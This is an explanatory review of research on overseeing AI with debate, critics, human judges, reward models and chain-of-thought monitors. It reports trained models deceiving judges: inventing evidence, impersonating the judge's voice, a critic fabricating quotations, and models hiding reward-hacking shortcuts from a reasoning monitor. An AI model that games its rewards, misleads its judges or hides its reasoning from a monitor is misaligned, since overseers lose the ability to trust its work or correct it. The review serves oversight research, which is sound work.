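Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions. The researchers selected the questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, had got exactly one of each person's four wrong. Someone who accepted all the model's original answers would therefore score 75%. Participants scored about 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, which was worse than the model alone.

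Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each choice. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

Across both groups, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model's responses during the conversation supported the right answer. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its responses, which a consistently deceptive model would not produce, or worked out the answer from information in those responses.

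### Research that strengthened a wrong belief

People might do better with more time and a source other than the model. Recchia and colleagues therefore paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each in the same fields. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

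The freelancers with suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer and did no research. The suggestions were often poor. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, the research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. In the conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), several participants say they found nothing that contradicted the answer and took that as support for it. One felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

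This kind of research can easily miss a wrong answer, because the argument for it may be mostly true. Suppose GPT-4 says that a witness's statement is admissible in court because it meets five conditions, but it meets only four. Someone who looks up those four and confirms each one will feel more certain every time, although the answer depends on the fifth. Confirmation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

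Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have brought people's accuracy closer to the model's, which would help the weakest judges and hold back the best. This comparison can't establish that, because the group had only ten people and they were not randomly assigned.

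### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

If people accept an answer because they find nothing against it, a second model could look for objections. Debate uses a second model in this way, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces how experiments on debate have developed.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about long stories, gave them limited time with the text and showed them arguments for opposing answers. The arguments did not help, whether people saw one round or two.

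In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges and let only the debaters read it. Debate now worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Zhang and colleagues note that judges made many of their errors in the consultancies because the expert obscured the relevant evidence.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues again hid the story from the judges, but used language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, a stronger expert made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whichever side it argued.

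Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic, with weak models as judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer without help.

The difference between these results makes sense if debate is better at supplying facts than at improving someone's reasoning. Suppose the question is whether a captain in a story sold his ship. A judge who can't see the story can only guess until a debater quotes the sentence in which he signs the papers, but a judge who has the story could find that sentence herself. A judge may see every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is valid, in which case the debater has to help her follow the argument. Overseers will probably need both kinds of help, because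 an AI agent may have read a million lines of code that its overseer hasn't, and draw a conclusion from them that she can't follow.

The comparison with consultancy also made debate look better than it would in normal use. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. If the same model could choose which answer to defend, and chose the right one 90% of the time, that judge would be right 90% of the time. If judges of debates are right 80% of the time, debate is 30 points better than the first kind of consultancy and 10 points worse than the second.

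In 2024, Fabien Roger used the term "open consultancy" for a setup in which a single AI chooses which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues found that, with weak models as judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. Debate led to better verdicts when the stronger model was wrong and worse ones when it was right. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

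Assigning models wrong answers to defend is still useful for understanding models that set out to deceive, because they would also argue for claims they know are false. It also gives researchers enough wrong answers to study. But it does not show whether adding an opponent would work better than simply trusting a model that is usually right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed both of these advantages. In their experiments, a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A copy of the same model, the critic, reads it and decides for itself whether to agree. Each speaks twice, and a weaker model that can see the whole problem and the solution decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison, a form of open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles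 whose solutions a program can mark.

They did not score the judges by accuracy, which flatters a judge who accepts everything when most solutions are right. They used a measure called macro-F1. For right solutions, the F1 score is

2 × right solutions accepted / (all right solutions + all solutions accepted).

The F1 score for wrong solutions is calculated like the one for right solutions, but with rejections in place of acceptances. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 score is 140/170, or 82%, for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

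The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
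| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairs of models and made no clear difference to the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, because those instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic.

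According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic told it. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge. Yet in all five pairs, including those two, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them. So even if good work is easier to recognise than to produce, a critic is useful only if it recognises good work better than the judge does alone.

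Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which both conditions held. The task was to write a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point's subtree has size 3 and the other two subtrees have size at least 1 each. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than the number of points, so it would try to build a three-point tree with a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the task, found no problem and accepted the program. With a critic, who pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case and rejected the program.

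In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for the input 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, had the program's code but drew up what looked like a table of checks without reading it. The table included a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain, and the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

### Why one objection was enough

Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, adding a critic lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. An advocate with no opponent can make any solution look better, so judges accept more solutions, both right and wrong. A critic can give the judge a specific reason to reject a solution, such as an input that breaks the program. If the program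 is sound, no such input exists, and a judge who tries the critic's example will find that the program handles it correctly. The critics seldom invented faults, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the second round of speeches, the judges in those three pairs gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Once a judge has traced a failing input, there is little left to argue about, and judges who had not checked the critic's first objection did no better after a second speech. Using two independent consultants instead of a critic did not close the gap on the programming tasks either. For a single verdict, an overseer could therefore ask for one critique and skip the longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals help when developers use debate to train a model.

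With only five pairs, the explanation is still a hypothesis. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, and the two without a gain met neither condition, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. The tasks also suited critics unusually well, because a critic can often demonstrate a flaw in a program with one input that anyone can try. A flaw in a research plan may instead be a doubtful assumption that nobody can test quickly.

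Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies record whether the judge reached the right verdict but not whether it found the real flaw. A judge might reject a proof because the third line looks odd, when the error is in the ninth. These studies would count that verdict as correct, but the judge may accept the next flawed proof if all its lines look normal. *FindTheFlaws* supplies solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, code and Lojban with the errors marked, so that researchers can score the judge's reasons as well.

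### People judging debates in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people and a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). They then either read a debate with three short turns per side or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The researchers hid nothing from them, but the participants knew little about the subject, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about it.

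Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who judged a debate alone and went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a consultant. The groups' different starting levels make this contrast less clear. People who score 41% on a choice between two statements would be expected to reach 50% if they guessed again. With about 90 people in the debate group, 58% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

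Another group read debates before discussing them with other participants. Reading the debates raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, though the rise was not statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The results from both groups suggest that debate helped people modestly. The later discussion did not change the second group's accuracy. Combining individual verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, giving the right answer 65% of the time.

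*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that used claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong opinions. Carro and colleagues report larger gains for human judges than those in that experiment, but their judges also had more room to improve.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger judges probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debates and could still be talked out of right answers.

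Discussion among AI judges could make their judgements worse. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues told some copies to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. When judges with the true belief were in the minority, they abandoned the right answer 17% of the time. When judges with the false belief were in the minority, they switched to the right answer only 9% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern was reversed. Judges in the minority abandoned the right answer 11% of the time and switched to it 28% of the time.

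Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. Also, the questions were hard only because people didn't know the facts. Following a debate about a long chain of reasoning would be harder for a judge than reading six short speeches.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

An AI critic can also assist a human reviewer directly, but the pair may do worse than the critic alone. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually made performance worse.

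In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried giving people only the cases they were likely to judge better than an AI system. They had people and the AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, the majority of several people 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

Jain and colleagues had the AI judge each sentence up to 50 times and measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. That share was 62% or less on 280 sentences, 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict of people was right on 71.3%. The researchers let people decide these 280 and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on this same set of sentences, so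 the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

They also tested ten ways for the AI to help people with the difficult sentences. When it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations from its sources, it helped them on sentences it had judged correctly without misleading them on the others. With this kind of help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had read the model's conclusion before they looked for evidence.

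As people became more practised, even the best kind of help, search results and quotations, stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A company using such a system would have to keep measuring whether the help still improved accuracy.

### What changes as the gap in ability grows

All these results concern particular pairs of judge and model. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger. They treated oversight as a contest and gave both sides Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. The four contests were debate, the party game Mafia, a war game and a search for back doors hidden in code. Elasky and colleagues report that, for the same gap in ratings, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but that they succeeded less often in all four contests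 as the overseen system grew stronger.

In the debates, more capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters made little difference. Recchia and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this, because the questions did not become harder as the models improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

As the gap in ability between critic and judge widens, the critic is more likely to notice something the judge has missed, but the judge is less likely to be able to check it. Debate might therefore help most when the gap is neither very small nor very large. Carro and colleagues point out that this fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate can reduce accuracy both when the judge is much weaker than the debaters and when it is the same model. It may also explain why debate did not help Claude Sonnet 4, which is close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5,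 or the small open models, which are far below it. The human judges fit the pattern less well. They probably knew the least about the subjects, yet they improved, perhaps because someone can be good at following an argument without knowing the facts.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on a critic. An overseer can compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's on a sample of work with known answers, then read the transcripts to see whether the judge tested the critic's objections or only summarised them. If the judge does not test the objections, more argument is unlikely to make the verdicts more accurate, though it may well make the judge more confident in them.

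## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge

A judge may be accurate on the answers she usually sees and still fail once a model trains on her verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. If the reward is the judge's approval, training favours right answers, but also any wrong answers she accepts.

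Suppose a judge accepts only one wrong answer in 100. She has a 99% chance of catching any single wrong answer. If a model tries 500 of them, and each has an independent chance of fooling her, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or about 99.3%.

The harm this does depends on how hard the question is. If the judge accepts every right answer and half of the model's answers are right, about 99% of the answers she accepts are right. If only one answer in 1,000 is right, she accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one, so training mostly rewards wrong answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward by exploiting such errors instead of doing the task better.

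Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured the effect of such a search in 2026 without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, and a weaker model scored them. On programming questions, choosing the highest-scoring solution from a larger sample raised the judge's score but produced solutions that worked less often. On puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the same search raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When a critic commented on each program before the judge scored it, accuracy no longer fell.

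### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training on approval can also mislead people. They used small models and two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it and could run it.

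Asking people for every reward would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the questions, they used reward models trained to predict either human verdicts on similar arguments or human preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training | Rise in share of wrong answers accepted |
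|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. In the first case, people did worse than chance. The models had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tried. For example, a program that adds up prices correctly but fails on very large totals will pass if nobody tests a large total.

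Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that looks for deception in a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but did no better than chance here. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but overseers are often short of time too.

### A mathematics test with hidden answers

Debate might prevent this, because an opponent can point out the flaw the judge would miss. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters to argue for assigned answers about a story. Judges reached more accurate verdicts as the debaters improved. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, points out that a more accurate supervisor is useful, but the real goal is training that makes the model's own answers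 more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested that at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

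The problems had known answers, which the researchers hid from the judge and used only to measure the results. They compared three kinds of training:

- **Judge alone.** The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right, and Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour.
- **Debate.** The same model also plays Bob, who criticises the solution before the judge decides. If Alice wins six of the eight verdicts, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
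- **True answers.** A program rewards Alice only if her final answer matches the correct one. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

Kenton and colleagues tracked Alice's reward, the accuracy of her final answers, and how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. For the last of these they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is

(right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong).

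A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose Alice gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Alice's average reward is 0.62 and the judge scores 0.71. Later she still gets 60 right, but the judge accepts 59 of those and 30 of the wrong ones. Her average reward rises to 0.89, while the judge's score falls to 0.37. Someone who saw only the reward would think she had become much better at mathematics.

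That is roughly what happened with the judge alone, except that Alice's accuracy also fell after an early peak. She learned to write comments in the judge's or Bob's voice that approved of her solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon and answered 128. But if letters 2 and 5 remain, for example, letter 9 may come before, between or after them, or may already have been typed. That makes four possible orders, and Alice counted only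 one. The correct total is 704. Alice repeatedly said her reasoning was clear and correct, and the judge retraced her steps and accepted them.

### Why a lasting gain matters more than a higher peak

On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. In absolute terms the gain was only about two percentage points. The figures also come from few training runs: three with the judge alone, four with debate and one with true answers.

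Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, but with debate it levelled off near its highest point. Developers who had the correct answers could stop training at the peak or train on those answers. Without them, developers see only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall. A method that stays accurate when training runs too long is therefore more useful than one with a slightly higher peak.

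Debate training was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower training might itself postpone reward hacking, so some of the stability may not be due to Bob. However, neither Alice nor Bob seemed to improve much after about 40% of the training, and the judge still did not lose its accuracy as it had without Bob.

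A further experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice then fooled it faster. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice answer Bob's criticism helped more, almost restoring the accuracy that debate had achieved with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from rebuttals with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals did not improve single verdicts. The value of a rebuttal may therefore depend on how much the judge can work out alone and whether the model is in training.

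Reward hacking also spread easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, what a model learned from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while its ability to please the judge suffered less. They suggest that different problems need different mathematics, but a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, so a model can reuse one persuasive trick on all of them.

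### How the critic learned to fool the judge

In early experiments without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title as the paper that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words solved the problem, though Bob could still reason privately at any length.

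Bob's lies do limited harm as long as Alice's right answers earn more reward than her wrong ones. If her right answers win two of the eight verdicts and her wrong ones win none, she can still learn to give right answers. If Bob wins all eight either way, her reward no longer depends on whether she is right, so she can't learn anything from it.

Some of Bob's critiques were good. In one problem, Alice found a minimum by assuming that an equation had three positive solutions. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one at that minimum, and the judge correctly ruled against Alice. But Bob also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems, and used bold type and capital letters. The usual instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions. Early in training Bob often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it received more reward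 when Alice lost.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this to some extent, because developers would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They want Bob to argue as hard as possible against every solution, like a lawyer defending a client whether or not the client is guilty. They are less happy with the theatrics and with a word limit that may stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. If a proof goes wrong because two definitions differ slightly, 150 words may not be enough to show the judge why that matters.

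However, the critic's strength can't simply be fixed in advance. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside Alice did no better than the judge alone. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's results, in which choosing the most damaging of several critiques helped almost no more than using an ordinary one. One possible explanation is that Arcadia Alignment searched for the best answer to each question separately, whereas a model in training can learn a trick that works on a fixed critic across thousands of questions. A critic that also learns has a chance to respond. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't detect such tricks.

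### A second experiment with a less encouraging judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with baseless criticism as training went on, and the judge rejected correct solutions more often. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes called a solution correct at first, then attacked it in its last speech, when nobody could reply.

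Several differences may explain the contrast. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems, which their model could already solve nearly perfectly. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 600 words), which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. They also kept critiques much shorter, which probably mattered most, because their own critic took over the debate when critiques were longer.

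The two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest, since solutions improved in both even though the critic learned to manipulate the judge. Wells and colleagues' results also show why accuracy is an incomplete measure of a judge. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects wrong ones even more often, but its verdicts are unreliable for deciding which answers to accept.

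All these methods need debaters that try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two copies of a model that already had goals of its own might cooperate to fool the judge. They plan to start with a model that doesn't do this and keep it from learning to. As a mild test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training soon taught Alice to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more often. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change.

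### Training a model to give checkable answers

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that a weaker judge finds easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested one such method, prover-verifier training, on school mathematics in 2024. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, then trains in two roles. Both roles reward solutions that the verifier accepts, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats.

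Suppose the verifier accepts any solution with a neat final line, and the sneaky prover learns to exploit this. In the next round, the verifier is trained on many wrong solutions of this kind and learns to rely on other features. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's. By contrast, training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check.

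The method needs correct answers to train the verifier, so developers can't apply it directly to questions whose answers nobody can check. They would have to hope that a model trained on questions with known answers would also write clearly when answering these.

Clear presentation alone does not seem to prevent reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to write solutions in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, perhaps because Alice focused on the format instead of the mathematics. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions also led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness.

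### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge who reads it may find an admission missing from the answer. For example, a model might write that it can't fix a program and will alter the tests instead. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that a monitor with access to such reasoning was much better at detecting reward hacking in programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

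Penalising a model for such plans rewards two changes equally, since the model can stop taking shortcuts or stop mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence of the second change from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

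If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, a monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed about 11 of 100 shortcuts at the start and about 46 of 126 at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often, although the evidence comes from only two small runs.

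Developers can read a model's reasoning to find out that something has gone wrong, as long as they neither reward nor penalise that reasoning. Once the reward depends on the reasoning, the model has the same incentive to mislead readers in its reasoning as in its answers.

### Whether a sincere judge rewards honesty

Debate has a related weakness. If the judge sides with whichever debater seems more likely to be right, the debaters may have little reason to be honest, even if the judge is sincere.

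In the earlier dispute over 1,024 numbers, the judge can look up only one. Alice answers first and gives a wrong total. Bob asks for the sum of each half of the list, and Alice refuses. If the judge knows that the first speaker is right 95% of the time, her best guess is still that Alice is right. Splitting the list would only expose Alice to a check, so Alice has no reason to do it. Bob could split the list instead, but the judge would have more sums that she cannot verify and little reason to change her mind.

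A different difficulty arises early in training, when both debaters are often wrong. If Bob catches Alice in one small mistake, the judge learns little about whether Bob's answer is better. Bob may therefore earn nothing for a sound objection, and training won't encourage Bob to make more.

A judge can avoid this by enforcing rules instead of reporting what she believes. She can rule against a debater who refuses to justify a disputed claim, and she can accept an unchallenged claim by assuming that its author could have defended it. The debaters then have a reason to split the list and to challenge false sums. But a judge who follows these rules must sometimes rule against the side she thinks is right, and a debater can exploit the rules with a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. *Empirical Progress on Debate* suggests a less rigid rule, under which the judge accepts arguments only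 from debaters who are clearly arguing in good faith, and each debater helps expose the other's violations.

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments was close to a sincere one. It was told to decide only whether Alice's final answer was correct, and Bob received no penalty merely for making a false statement. Alice's answers still improved, so a sincere judge can reward correct answers on problems it can partly work out. Averaging eight verdicts may have helped, because an objection that changed only two of them still affected the reward.

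Bob's behaviour fits the objection better. When the judge was too weak to do much mathematics, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In another experiment, Bob trained against fixed solutions and earned a reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing Alice. Bob learned this only slowly, even though a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so being able to recognise a correct solution was evidently not enough to convince the judge.

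These results don't show that sincerity was the cause. Bob's reward was higher whenever Alice lost, which would give Bob an incentive to lie to almost any judge who could be fooled. The judge also never changed, so it could not learn from experience that Alice was usually right and stop listening to Bob, as a person who judged thousands of debates might well do.

Other ways of rewarding debaters have problems too. In prover-estimator debate, the reward depends on whether one debater's probabilities are consistent, so no judge has to decide who sounds more credible. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under those rules, with rewards carefully matched to the theory, and still report misaligned incentives. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that new debate formats, or better rules in the judge's instructions, might stop critics from bluffing. One test would be to repeat their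 training with a judge that rules against any debater it catches inventing a quotation.

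## Whether a judge tested on known answers can be trusted on unknown ones

To score a judge, researchers need to know which verdicts are right. The experiments with critics used programs that a computer could test, and the debates about stories used questions with an answer key. Even sandwiching needs experts to mark the answers at the end. But people need judges most for questions that nobody can mark, so an overseer has to infer how a judge will do on those from how it did on questions with known answers.

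Suppose a company can eventually check 70% of the reports that its AI agents write, and its reviewer turns out to be right about 90% of those. Her overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63%, if she is wrong about all the remaining reports, to 93%, if she is right about all of them. She will probably do worse on the reports that nobody can check, because the experiments, proofs and records that people usually use to check a report also help a reviewer judge it.

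*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a case in which the correct answers were unknown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents and the company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material, and its investigators still doubted whether the models' account was accurate. Planting invented events in the transcripts and counting how many the models found would have measured only how well the models find the kinds of events somebody thought to plant.

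### What could support the inference

Random sampling justifies extending a judge's test results to untested questions if someone could answer any of those questions with enough effort. Suppose AI reviewers approve 10,000 code changes, and engineers then pick 300 at random and spend a day checking each one. If they find six bad changes, their best estimate is that 2% of the approved changes are bad, and they can be 95% confident that the share is below 4%. This works because every change had the same chance of being picked. The sample can't include questions that nobody could answer with any amount of effort.

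To trust a judge on questions with unknown answers, an overseer needs some explanation of why the judge succeeds on known ones. Two reviewers might both score 90% on old papers, one by repeating each paper's main experiment and the other mostly by recognising good laboratories. The first will probably do well on a new paper with a surprising conclusion, but the second may not.

The same problem arises when developers train a model on one task and hope it will be good at another. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal dishonesty. Nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result, or get better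 at judging the real task.

Some evidence suggests that results on known tests can carry over to an unseen one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. The study used benchmarks rather than human judgement to measure whether a method worked. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way, so several varied tests were a better guide than a single one.

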